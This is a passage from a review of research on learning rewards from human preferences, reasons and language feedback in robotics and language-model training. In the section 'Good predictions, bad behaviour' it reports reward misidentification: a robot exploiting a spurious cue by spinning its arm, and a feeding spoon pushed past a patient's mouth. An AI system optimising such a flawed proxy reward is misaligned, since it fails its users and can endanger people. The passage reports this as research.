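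Basu and colleagues had expected a more accurate model of the user to help. They explain that volume removal interacts badly with the skipping model, so the learner chooses less useful questions. They do not describe the mechanism, but it may lie in the scoring. A question can score up to 0.93 if the user gives both a choice and a reason, because there are 14 possible outcomes (two choices times seven reasons), but at most 0.5 if the user gives only a choice. The learner will therefore reject an excellent comparison if the skipping model predicts that the user will skip the reason, and may choose a poor comparison that is likely to get one.

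The same scoring should have helped the learner avoid pairs of identical trajectories. When the model leaves out skipping, such a pair makes all 14 outcomes equally likely and gets the top score of 0.93, so adding reasons does not fix the fault in volume removal. When the model includes skipping, it predicts no reason for such a pair, and the score falls to 0.5. The learner still did worse, so avoiding skips must have hurt it more than avoiding identical pairs helped. Basu and colleagues name information gain as another way to choose questions, but did not try it.

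The learner also ignored any information in the skip itself. In the simulation, a skip meant that several features contributed about equally, which is evidence about the weights, just as an equal answer is. Real people might skip for other reasons, such as not having paid attention.

### The study with ten people

Ten undergraduate and graduate students, all with at least a year of driving experience, took part in the main study. Each answered 20 forced choices without reasons and 20 with them, and could skip if unsure. The learner produced two reward functions for each person, one from each format. For each of ten new traffic situations, participants then saw the best trajectory according to each of their two reward functions and said which they preferred.

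Participants chose the trajectory learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher for matching what they wanted, matching what they expected, driving like a car they would like to ride in, and combining safety with efficiency.

The participants judged the driving itself, which is a strength because a learner can get closer to the true weights without the car driving noticeably better, as happened with the slider in 2021. But the sample was small. Ten people each judged ten situations, giving 100 choices, and all ten choices from one person depend on the same two learned reward functions, so the result is closer to ten observations than to a hundred.

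At the end, participants rated the reason questions on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.8 for usefulness, 5.9 for making the car's workings more transparent, and 6.3 for improving their ability to compare the trajectories. These ratings cover only the reason questions, so they do not show how much better the format was than plain comparisons.

The participants did compare the two formats on other qualities, and rated the car that asked for reasons as more intelligent, effective and trustworthy. They had already seen how each version drove, so they may have trusted this one more because it drove better rather than because it asked for reasons. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, attributes the trust to the questions, which reveal something about how the car works. The list of reasons shows people what the car takes into account. However, the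 study measured only reported trust, and other experiments on trust are needed to separate these explanations.

### Twenty questions, but up to forty answers

Each participant answered 20 questions in each format, giving 20 answers when asked only for choices and up to 40 when also asked for reasons. The extra answers were likely to teach the learner something. A stricter test would have compared 20 choices and 20 reasons with 40 choices.

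Time would be an even better basis, but Basu and colleagues do not report how long the answers took. Giving a reason is probably quicker than making another comparison, since the person does not have to watch two more trajectories. But deciding which of seven features mattered most is harder than picking a favourite. The participants said they were willing to do the extra work, but they answered only 20 questions, and a car owner who has to answer 200 might feel differently.

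The study therefore shows that reasons improve learning per question. It leaves open whether they improve it per answer or per minute.

### Easier pairs

The rise in the choice coefficient from 1.6 to 5.65 raises a more serious doubt. Taken at face value, it means that people who also gave reasons made far fewer mistakes in their choices. If one option is better by half a unit, someone with a coefficient of 1.6 picks it 69% of the time, and someone with 5.65 picks it 94% of the time.

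Basu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Answering reason questions may make people better at comparing, and most people in the pilot thought it did. But the learner also picked different pairs for questions that included a reason. Those pairs had smaller differences overall and differed on only a few features, which makes the reason more informative and may also make the choice easier.

The Bradley-Terry rule cannot represent this kind of ease, because it depends only on the total difference in reward. Suppose a passenger gives speed and distance equal weight. In one pair, A is one unit better than B on speed and equal on distance. In another, A is three units better on speed and two units worse on distance. The total difference is one unit in both pairs, so the rule predicts equally reliable answers, but most people would find the first pair easier.

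The economics paper *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) measures how easy a comparison is by dividing the total difference in value by the sum of the differences on each attribute, ignoring their signs. The easy pair scores 1/1 = 1, the maximum, and the hard pair scores 1/5 = 0.2. A comparison is easier under this measure when the difference is concentrated in fewer attributes, and the learner in the 2018 study picked pairs that differ on few features.

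The coefficient could have risen without people making fewer mistakes, because it measures reliability relative to the difference in reward. Someone who is right 83% of the time has a coefficient of 1.6 if the options differ by one unit, but 5.65 if they differ by only 0.28 units. The reason format used pairs with smaller differences, which may explain some of the rise. Basu and colleagues report the coefficients but not how often people chose correctly.

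The difference in reliability is large enough to matter, as the table below shows for the hurried and cautious passengers with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. For choices, A is one unit faster and B keeps one unit more distance. For reasons, A is better by one unit on both speed and distance, so the choice itself provides no information.

| Answer | Noise coefficient | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
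| Choice, estimated without reason questions | 1.6 | 0.24 bits |
| Reason, as assumed by the learner | 2.5 | 0.47 bits |
| Reason, as estimated in the pilot | 3.8 | 0.73 bits |
| Choice, estimated with reason questions | 5.65 | 0.91 bits |

The units are arbitrary, so the exact gains do not carry over to the driving study. But in this example, making the choices more reliable adds 0.67 bits, almost as much as the reason does. If easier pairs account for most of the rise in reliability, a learner could get much of the benefit by showing people those pairs without asking for reasons.

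Some evidence suggests that easier pairs are enough to produce better behaviour. In the 2019 study by Bıyık and colleagues, nobody gave reasons, and the two methods differed only in how they selected pairs. At the end, participants saw the best trajectory according to each method's learned weights, for the simulated car and the tossing robot. They significantly preferred the one from information gain, which had selected the easier pairs, and this is the same kind of result as the 74%.

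A recent experiment also supports the other explanation. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a simulated robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot had already seen demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance from a person. The experiment varied whether the robot discarded what it had inferred about that feature, which directed its questions toward the feature, and whether a short message before the questions named the feature. Twelve people tried all four combinations, with ten questions for each of two tasks. The researchers told them what the robot should aim for, so the true reward was known.

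Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The message also made the questions feel easier and reduced the participants' workload. Getting people to think about a particular feature can therefore make their choices more useful. Asking for a reason may do this too, especially after the first few questions, when people expect to be asked.

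However, the experiment does not settle what happened in 2018. Its participants never gave reasons, and the learner that asked better questions also started from better beliefs. In the simulations by Merker and colleagues, much of the improvement seems to have come from discarding misleading beliefs.

Directing attention to one feature also had a drawback. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the simulated learner with the message improved at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Some participants noticed the same difficulty. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features personally. With a reason question, people name one feature but can still weigh all seven when they choose, which may avoid some of this difficulty.

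Basu and colleagues tested only two conditions, which differed in both how pairs were selected and whether people were asked for a reason. To separate the explanations, researchers could show other people the pairs that the 2018 learner selected for its reason questions, without asking for reasons. They could also ask for reasons about pairs selected for plain comparisons.

### The limits of a fixed list

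Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the designer knows the relevant features in advance and can explain them to the user. Their participants were comfortable with the seven features, but a neural network that learns its own features from data may have none that a designer could list.

Even when the features are easy to explain, the list can leave out the real reason for a choice. Someone who disliked hard braking would not have found it on the 2018 list. They could skip the question or pick something close, such as speed, which the learner would then treat as the real reason. Basu later wrote that the features mainly covered legal driving, which is a small part of what people care about.

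People's weights can also change during a drive. Basu gives the example of a passenger who is happy to let another car merge, gets annoyed when it cuts in and slows down, and then wants to overtake it. A learner that fits one fixed set of weights would treat the second preference as noise. The passenger might accurately answer "distance from other cars" the first time and "speed" the second, but the 2018 learner would average the two.

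A feature's name may also not match what the computer measures. In the 2018 study, the road-edge feature rewarded distance from the edge whether the car was on or off the road, so a car that had already left the road scored better the further away it drove. A participant who named that feature probably meant that the car should stay on the road, but the learner would have put more weight on a formula that could reward driving further off it. Basu corrected the formula in later work.

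## Later studies with people: naming features, being shown features, commenting in words

In the 2018 driving study, the people who gave reasons also saw different pairs and had to think about features, so it is unclear which of these led to the better driving. Three studies from 2024 combined these elements differently. In one, people named the features that mattered to them. In another, the software showed people features, but they gave no reasons. In the third, people watched a single trajectory and typed how the robot should change it.

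### Naming the features that mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people up to three questions about a pair of mushrooms, A and B. People first chose the better mushroom. They then chose again for each feature, for instance between A's colour and B's. Finally, they described in words which features had mattered to their choice of mushroom.

The answers about single features show which values a person likes, but not how much each feature counts. The learner treats each answer as a comparison on one feature. It assumes that a mushroom's reward is the sum of the rewards for its features, and applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the reward for colour alone, then for shape alone, and so on.

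The description shows which features count, and the learner mainly uses what the person leaves out. Suppose mushroom A scores 0 for poison and 1 for size, while mushroom B scores 10 for poison and 2 for size. The person picks A and mentions only poison. The learner treats size as irrelevant to this choice, so it swaps the two sizes and adds an invented comparison to its data, in which the person prefers a mushroom with poison 0 and size 2 to one with poison 10 and size 1.

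The original choice would also fit someone who likes small mushrooms and doesn't care about poison. The invented pair rules that person out, because the mushroom preferred in that pair is the larger one. If the answers contain no mistakes, the two pairs together imply that one unit of size counts for less than ten units of poison.

The learner invents a pair for every possible combination of swaps. With six features, someone who mentions only one leaves five to swap, which gives up to 31 invented pairs from a single answer. Mentioning three gives up to seven, and mentioning all six gives none. The method should therefore help most when a person cares about few features.

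It can also go wrong. Suppose colour adds 1.0 to the preferred mushroom's lead, shape and smell add 0.7 each, and the person mentions only colour because it mattered most. If the learner swaps both shape and smell, the lead of 2.4 becomes a deficit of 0.4. The person would now prefer the other mushroom, but the learner records the opposite. The 2018 learner took the same kind of answer to mean only that the named feature probably contributed more than any other. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only the values in the pair, and they do not assume that an unmentioned feature never matters.

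Peng and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users who made no mistakes and mentioned exactly the features that affected the reward. The mushrooms appeared as images and had six features with three possible values each. The true reward depended on one, three or all six features. They compared choices alone, choices with answers about single features, choices with descriptions, and all three together. They measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the best mushrooms. Choices alone did worst, each addition helped, and learning was fastest with all three. The gain was largest when the reward depended on few features. They show the gains as curves, without giving numbers.

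A second task used flights with eight features, such as price and number of stops. The descriptions came from people in an earlier study, one of whom wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model, reduced each description to a list of the features it mentioned. The full format again led to faster learning than choices alone, so the method can work with untidy language. But these people were describing a goal the earlier researchers had given them, which is easier than explaining a choice of their own.

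The same is true of the main study with people. Peng and colleagues recruited 36 participants online and divided them into three groups of 12. One group only chose between mushrooms, another was also asked about single features, and the third did both and described the important features. Everyone answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions. The researchers showed participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it.

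The results resembled those of the simulations, and the full format again did best, especially when few features mattered. This shows that people can pass on a reason that is in front of them. The design does not test whether they could have found the reason in their own minds. No group gave choices and descriptions without the answers about single features, so the study with people also lacks the format closest to a plain reason question.

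### Pointing out features without asking why

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, wanted to stop people from overlooking details. They had watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm putting cans into bins. Some missed details such as a slight collision between a can and the table, and others did not know what to look for or got bored.

Their labelling tool calculates 11 features of each trajectory, including collisions, path length and power use. Next to the two videos, it shows a chart of the feature on which each trajectory is most unusual. Buttons let the person jump to important moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot lifts the can highest. People choose between the videos as usual, without giving a reason.

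The tool also controls the order of the pairs, starting with trajectories that differ clearly. It regularly repeats an earlier pair, then praises people who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't. Both functions have little to do with showing features.

In the main study, 21 people used the tool and 21 others used a plain page with the two videos. Each person labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeats. People with the tool gave the same answer as before on 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for the others, a statistically significant difference. They also found it easier to decide what to judge by, and were less bored. Mental effort was about the same, at 3.0 out of 7 with the tool and 3.3 without it.

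The 21 people using the plain page were almost as confident as the others, but 18 of them had not considered power use, 14 had not considered contact force and 8 had not considered the gripper's angle to the can. Power use and contact force are not visible in a video, so for these features the tool gave people new information as well as directing their attention.

The result is only weak evidence that attention to features improves choices, because the researchers never tested the feature display apart from the ordering and the messages. Only people with the tool read messages about how careful their answers were, and knowing that their answers were being checked could have made them more consistent.

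Each of the 435 possible pairs came up about five times in both groups, so the tool did not simply give people easier pairs, as may have happened in 2018. The repeated pairs may still have been easier. Both systems drew repeats at random from the pairs a person had already labelled, so early pairs had more chances to be repeated, and the tool showed the most distinct pairs first.

Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. Someone who always picks the video with fewer collisions will be very consistent, even if they care about other things too. A chart that highlights one unusual feature could encourage this shortcut. Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to train a reward model and test whether it learned more from the more consistent answers.

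The 2026 coffee-cup experiment by Merker and colleagues is better evidence, because naming a feature before the questions improved the learned reward itself. But it does not isolate attention either. When the message named a feature, the learner also treated the answers as if people had ignored every other feature, and it chose its questions on that assumption. Some of the improvement could come from these changes to the learner.

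### Saying what should change

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, had people watch one trajectory instead of comparing two, and type a comment such as "move faster" or "avoid the pan better".

To use such comments, the learner first trains on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. A neural network turns every trajectory and sentence into a list of numbers, and training adjusts these numbers so that the sentence points in the direction from the first trajectory to the second. When a user then types "move faster", the learner adds the sentence's numbers to those of the trajectory on the screen. The sum represents an imaginary, faster trajectory, and the learner applies the Bradley-Terry rule as if the user had preferred this imaginary trajectory to the real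 one.

The learner also uses what the person didn't type. Someone who writes "move faster" could have asked the robot to stay further from the pan, so the learner assumes that more speed would be the bigger improvement. Peng and colleagues' learner also uses omissions, but it assumes that an unmentioned feature made no difference, whereas this one assumes only that it was less urgent. In simulations, the learner did better with both kinds of evidence than with either alone.

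A comment of this kind replaces the comparison instead of explaining it, because the person never chooses between two real options. The study can show whether comments teach a robot better than choices do, but not what a reason adds to a choice.

Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and made 20 forced choices, and half the people started with the comments. After every five questions, they rated the trajectory the learner currently ranked best. These ratings were significantly higher overall when the robot learned from comments, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth comment.

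At the end, participants rated how quickly the robot had adapted, whether they had noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their trust and experience. The average score was 23.9% higher for comments. This widely quoted figure measures people's impressions, not how accurately the robot learned what they wanted.

The forced choices were also at a disadvantage. Both formats used random trajectories, so people had to choose between some that were nearly the same, with no "about equal" button. The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), notes that people spent time thinking over these pairs. Choosing pairs by information gain would have avoided many of them, and an "about equal" answer might have let people get through the rest more quickly.

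Hirota and colleagues used information gain to pick the trajectories that people commented on. In a further study with ten people, this raised the average questionnaire score by 8.3% compared with random trajectories, but the ratings of the robot's behaviour did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute this to the small pool, since each person commented on 20 of only 32 trajectories, so the two methods would mostly pick the same ones.

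A list of features still shaped what the robot could learn from typed comments, even though people commenting were not restricted to a fixed list as they were in the 2018 study. Yang and colleagues generated the training sentences for the real robot from three features: its speed, its distance from the pan and its success at picking up the spoon. Someone who disliked jerky movements could have said so, but the robot could not have learned what they meant from its training data.

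### Minutes instead of questions

All three studies recorded time, but only the typed comments kept a clear advantage once it was taken into account.

Peng and colleagues report the results of statistical tests on how long people took, but not the times themselves. People who answered about every feature took significantly longer than people who only chose. People who answered the same questions and also wrote descriptions did not, which is odd, since they had more to do. The groups contained different people, so one may have had more slow workers than another. With 12 people in each group, the test could also easily miss a real difference. The result for the group that also wrote descriptions is compatible with a slowdown of almost one standard deviation, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Naming features clearly taught the learner more per pair, but it is unknown whether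 the learner also learned more per minute of people's time.

Labelling with the tool built by Lyu and colleagues took 31 minutes instead of 22.5, or 39% longer. A rough calculation suggests that the greater consistency just about made up for the extra time. If all pairs are equally hard and people don't remember their earlier answers, someone who repeats 79% of their choices picks the option they really prefer about 88% of the time, and someone who repeats 89% does so about 94% of the time. A choice between two options can then carry at most 0.47 bits at the lower consistency and 0.68 at the higher, an increase of 44%. The information per minute is therefore practically the same. This calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that the messages or easier repeats raised the consistency.

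Comments took 11.3% less time per question than forced choices, including the typing. People also preferred what the robot had learned from comments to what it had learned from the same number of choices, so comments were also better for the time spent. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments, and only one with that of choices, though more people found choices convenient than comments. However, no significance test is reported for the time difference, and all ten participants had already practised writing comments in an earlier experiment.

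Reason questions do not save this time, because the saving comes from watching one trajectory instead of two. If people watched the two trajectories one after the other, watching each took at most half the time of a comparison, so thinking of and typing a comment must have taken nearly 40% as long as a whole comparison, or more. Typing a comment after making a choice would add that much time, unless having just made the choice helped people write the comment faster.

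## Written reasons and misleading cues: a 2026 robot experiment

The case for asking people why they chose an option is strongest when the training data contains a misleading cue, a feature that accompanies the preferred option but isn't why the person preferred it. If the larger of two cubes is always red, someone who wants the larger cube and someone who wants the red one will answer every comparison the same way. A reason such as "because it is larger" distinguishes them, which more comparisons of the same kind can't do.

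In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (March 2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues created this situation in simulation. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses written reasons to steer the learner away from the cue.

### Good predictions, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed how much harm such cues can do. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. In a task where an arm had to reach a target, the reward model correctly predicted 96.6% of new comparisons, but a robot trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot folded its arm and spun, because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.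 In a feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front, and the reward model learned to favour pushing it further in the same direction, past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Testing the model on new comparisons doesn't reveal the fault, because those comparisons contain the same cue. The fault appears only when the robot searches for high-scoring behaviour and finds some unlike anything in the training data. Removing the irrelevant features from the model's input made the reaching robot perform much better, so Tien and colleagues suggested asking people which features are irrelevant. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, 2025) describes the same problem in reward models for language models.

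### Splitting a trajectory by the reason

ReCouPLe turns each trajectory, task description and reason into a list of numbers. A language model converts the task description and the reason, and a separate neural network converts the trajectory. Only the trajectory network is trained. The reward is again a weighted sum, with the trajectory's numbers as features and the task's numbers as weights.

A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's arrow into a part that points along the reason's arrow and a part at right angles to it:

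part along the reason = (trajectory · reason) / (reason · reason) × reason

part at right angles = trajectory − part along the reason

A dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. Suppose the reason "the cube is larger" is represented by (0.6, 0.8) and the task by (1, 0), so the reward is the trajectory's first number. A trajectory in which the robot picks up a large red cube is represented by (2, 1). Its dot product with the reason is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the reason's dot product with itself is 1. The part of the trajectory along the reason is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the reason.

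Suppose also that, halfway through training, the part along the reason depends on the cube's size and the other part on its colour.

| Cube picked up | Trajectory | Along the reason | At right angles | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Small blue | (0.1, 1.8) | (0.9, 1.2) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Large blue | (0.4, 2.2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
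| Small red | (1.7, 0.6) | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |

The training data contain only the first two rows. The large red cube leads by 1.9, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives the correct choice a probability of 87%, and an ordinary learner has little left to correct. But 1.6 of that lead comes from colour, so when the colours are swapped, the small red cube beats the large blue one by 1.3.

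ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the part of the reward along the reason. That part gives the large red cube a lead of only 0.3 and a probability of 57%, so training widens the gap. What happens to the rest of the reward depends on the variant:

- The strict variant, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises any difference in the rest of the reward. Here the penalty is 1.6² = 2.56, and it disappears only when colour makes no difference.
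- The loose variant, ReCouPLe-IC, pushes the lead along the reason to be larger than the lead from everything else. It also keeps the ordinary rule for the total reward.

Both variants limit how much of the reward can lie along the reason, to stop the other part from vanishing.

The strict variant suits data in which one reason explains nearly every choice and the options are otherwise alike, while the loose variant suits pairs that differ in many ways. For example, someone who prefers a trajectory for its firm grip may also like its speed, and the strict variant would train the learner to ignore speed in that pair.

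### Why the reason needs a second task

These formulas don't connect the arrow for "the cube is larger" with size, so the network has to learn the connection from the trajectories. If it were trained on only one task, in which the larger cube was always red, it could represent redness along that arrow and satisfy the strict variant perfectly.

Hwang and colleagues trained the model on several tasks at once. The larger cube was always red for picking up and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. The reason was the same sentence each time, so associating it with redness would help with picking and hurt with placing, while associating it with size would work for both. Without reasons, the model can more easily learn the rule "red for picking, blue for placing", because each task has its own description.

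The experiment showed that a written reason helps when the misleading cue points the other way in another task. It did not test reasons on one task alone, so it does not show that a reason identifies the right feature by itself.

### Results with the colours swapped

The learner received 1,000 comparisons for each task. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the trajectory with the larger cube got the higher reward, where guessing would score 0.5. They also tested a simple use of reasons, adapted from Peng and colleagues' 2024 method. It trains the preferred trajectory to point further along the reason but does not restrict the rest of the reward.

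| Tasks in training | Test task | No reasons | Simple use | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Picking | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| Two | Placing | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| Four | Picking | 0.707 | 0.700 | 0.773 | 0.600 |
| Four | Pushing | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four | Placing | 0.840 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 0.807 |
| Four | Pulling | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.867 |

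In the two-task setting, every method had scored at least 0.94 with the original colours, so the swap exposed a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. The strict variant avoided much of this fault. The learner without reasons relied on colour even though the task descriptions already mentioned the larger cube.

With four tasks, the strict variant's advantage nearly disappeared. It averaged 0.88, compared with 0.86 without reasons, and on pulling it scored lower than both the simple use of reasons and no reasons at all. The extra tasks seem to have provided some of the same benefit as the reasons, since they raised the picking score without reasons from 0.600 to 0.707. Despite the strict variant's lower score on pulling, robots trained on ReCouPLe's rewards did noticeably better at that task than those trained on the rewards from the other two methods.

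Most of the benefit came from restricting the rest of the reward. Without that restriction, the average for two tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the learner's 0.71 without reasons.

In these tests, the learner received the colours, sizes and positions of the cubes as numbers. Reasons helped more when the learner worked from camera images, where the average for four tasks was 0.705 without reasons, 0.889 with the simple use and 0.985 with the strict variant.

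Another image test used floor colour as the cue and gave several different reasons for each task. After the swap, the loose variant scored 0.793 and 0.900 on the two tasks, the strict variant 0.713 and 0.760, and the learner without reasons 0.367 and 0.227. These scores fit the expectation that the loose variant does better when reasons vary.

### Fewer reasons or more comparisons

People may not want to explain every choice, so Hwang and colleagues also tried giving reasons for only some of the pairs. The strict variant scored 0.783 on picking with reasons for 25% of the pairs and 0.820 with reasons for all of them. The fairer baseline is the learner trained on both tasks, which scored 0.600, although Hwang and colleagues compare 0.783 with the 0.540 of a learner trained on picking alone. Measured from 0.600, a quarter of the reasons provided most of the improvement. With reasons for half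 the pairs the score was 0.767, lower than with a quarter, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

They also varied the number of comparisons, again with two tasks and swapped colours.

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, no reasons | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.693 |
| Picking, strict | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.913 |
| Placing, no reasons | 0.667 | 0.760 | 0.820 | 0.767 |
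| Placing, strict | 0.747 | 0.847 | 0.940 | 0.920 |

These results can be compared per answer, unlike those of the 2018 driving study. On the picking task, the learner did better with 200 choices and 200 reasons than with 2,000 choices alone. On the placing task, where colour misled the learner less, it did about as well with those 400 answers as with 500 choices alone. The value of a reason therefore depends heavily on how misleading the cue is.

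A learner that can choose its pairs could also separate size from colour without a written reason, by asking for a single comparison between a large blue cube and a small red one. Merker and colleagues took this approach in their October 2026 work, and in simulation it beat standard question selection by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

But the robot first has to identify which feature might be misleading. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this by looking for features that vary widely between a person's demonstrations. If a cube were red in every demonstration, the method would treat its colour as something the person cared about, unless the language model that screens out irrelevant features removed it. Written reasons can help without the robot identifying a misleading feature first, and when nobody can produce the missing pair.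 Hwang and colleagues did not test whether adding a few pairs with swapped colours would have worked as well as adding reasons.

### Carrying a reason over to a new task

The same reason can apply to several tasks, so Hwang and colleagues also tested the learner on a task it had never seen. They trained the learner on pushing a puck, pushing the puck past a wall, and lifting it over a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each. The new task was to pick up the puck and place it with no wall in the way.

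Accuracy on the new task was 0.547 without reasons, barely better than guessing. The simple use of reasons raised it to 0.553, the loose variant to 0.627 and the strict variant to 0.663. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set had only 100 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. On one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, accuracy fell from 0.893 without reasons to 0.843 with the strict variant.

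In *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop version from 2025, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues held out pushing instead. The simple use of reasons provided most of the gain, raising accuracy from 0.328 to 0.695, and the loose variant reached 0.789. However, the learner without reasons also scored only 0.327 on one of its training tasks, so part of this gain came from fixing a more general failure.

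### Every reason was correct

A program, not people, made all the choices and wrote all the reasons in these experiments. It used the true reward and never gave a false reason. For the cubes, it always chose the trajectory with the larger cube and gave size as the reason. In a further test, it used 16 paraphrases of that reason, including "red cube is larger", and the strict variant's score on picking rose from 0.820 to 0.867.

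For the puck tasks, the program picked reasons by the rule that, in 2018, Basu and colleagues assumed people follow. It therefore usually named a component of the true reward that contributed a lot to the preferred trajectory's lead over the other trajectory. The reasons came from a list of 15 fixed sentences, such as "lifts puck cleanly".

The experiments therefore show how much correct reasons could add, but they don't measure the benefit of the reasons people actually give. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. A wrong reason could be especially harmful with the strict variant, which suppresses everything the reason leaves out. If someone wanted the larger cube but said "because it is red", the method would push the learner towards the misleading cue.

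### Letting people name their own criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (June 2026), Torne, Mahajan and colleagues used human judgements and tested the results on a real robot arm. Annotators watched videos of two attempts at a task and chose the better one on each of several criteria, such as speed or smoothness. They did not pick an overall winner, so their choices on each criterion replaced an overall choice instead of explaining it.

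A model that processes images and text learned to score an attempt at a task on any criterion named in words. The robot then trained on past attempts labelled with these scores. To get a fast, careful attempt, a user gives the robot high target scores for speed and care. The scores stay separate, so the robot can combine qualities it has never seen together. In one simulation, it learned to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg, although all the fast examples used the left-hand peg.

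People's own wording mattered less than the method's name suggests. It is clear that annotators wrote their own criteria for putting toast on a plate, but the researchers supplied the criteria for setting a table and putting a cube in a bowl. The paper is inconsistent about who supplied them for folding shorts. In the toast task, annotators used 41 labels across 295 pairs of videos, but these fell into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up about 285 times, so people seem to have judged nearly every pair by the same few criteria in varying words. The robot's final instructions used five criteria.

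The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 20 attempts per method on each task. For the overall choices, Torne and colleagues collected about as many answers as they had for the separate criteria, except for the shorts, where collecting that many would have taken too long.

| Task | Separate criteria | Overall choices | Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
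| Plating toast | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Folding shorts | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cube into the requested bowl | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The bowl task favours separate criteria, because the robot can't learn from an overall preference which bowl the user will want next time. But the advantage remains large without that task, at 0.73 compared with 0.39. People also gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast with separate criteria as with overall choices, because they watched a pair once and judged it several times. Separate criteria therefore did better both per answer and per minute, which the earlier studies of feature questions could not show.

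The paper does not report how many people judged the videos, and it credits three of its four authors with the real-world work, which included collecting preferences. The annotators may therefore have been few and unusually expert. No group judged the toast by a fixed list, so it is unknown whether letting people use their own wording helped. In a simulated task of putting two objects in the right boxes, overall choices did nearly as well as separate criteria, with a success rate of 0.79 compared with 0.84.

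Annotators could also mark two attempts as equivalent on a criterion, but the learner discarded those answers. Torne and colleagues did not test a misleading cue. The model learns what "hygiene" looks like from the videos, so if every hygienic attempt used a blue plate, it could learn to reward blue plates.

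## Tied answers in the training of language models

Ties are common when people compare the replies of language models, but most training methods don't account for them. Experiments since 2024 suggest that giving a tied pair an arbitrary winner does some harm. It is less clear whether ties are worth keeping, partly because in most of the experiments a program, not a person, decided what counted as a tie.

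### From comparisons to a trained model

In the older method of training a language model on comparisons, developers first train a reward model on them, usually with the Bradley-Terry rule, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the predominant method for aligning large language models. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, because a model that drifts too far often gives odd replies that the reward model overrates. Developers usually measure drift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the same replies.

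Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It calculates the reward from the language model itself:

reward of a reply = k × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The full formula adds a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels out in a comparison. The number k sets how strongly training penalises drift. (Papers call it β, but it is not the noise coefficient.)

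Suppose k is 0.5, and training has made reply A four times as likely as before and reply B half as likely. A then leads B by 0.5 × ln(4 / 0.5) = 1.04, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives A a 74% chance of being chosen. If the person chose A, DPO adjusts the model to widen this lead.

### Three ways to treat a tie

The simplest treatment is to discard ties, though this wastes judgements that someone paid for. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that Llama 3's developers dropped pairs with similar replies and Qwen2's developers used only the best and worst of several replies. Llama's annotators graded each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, training used only the top two.

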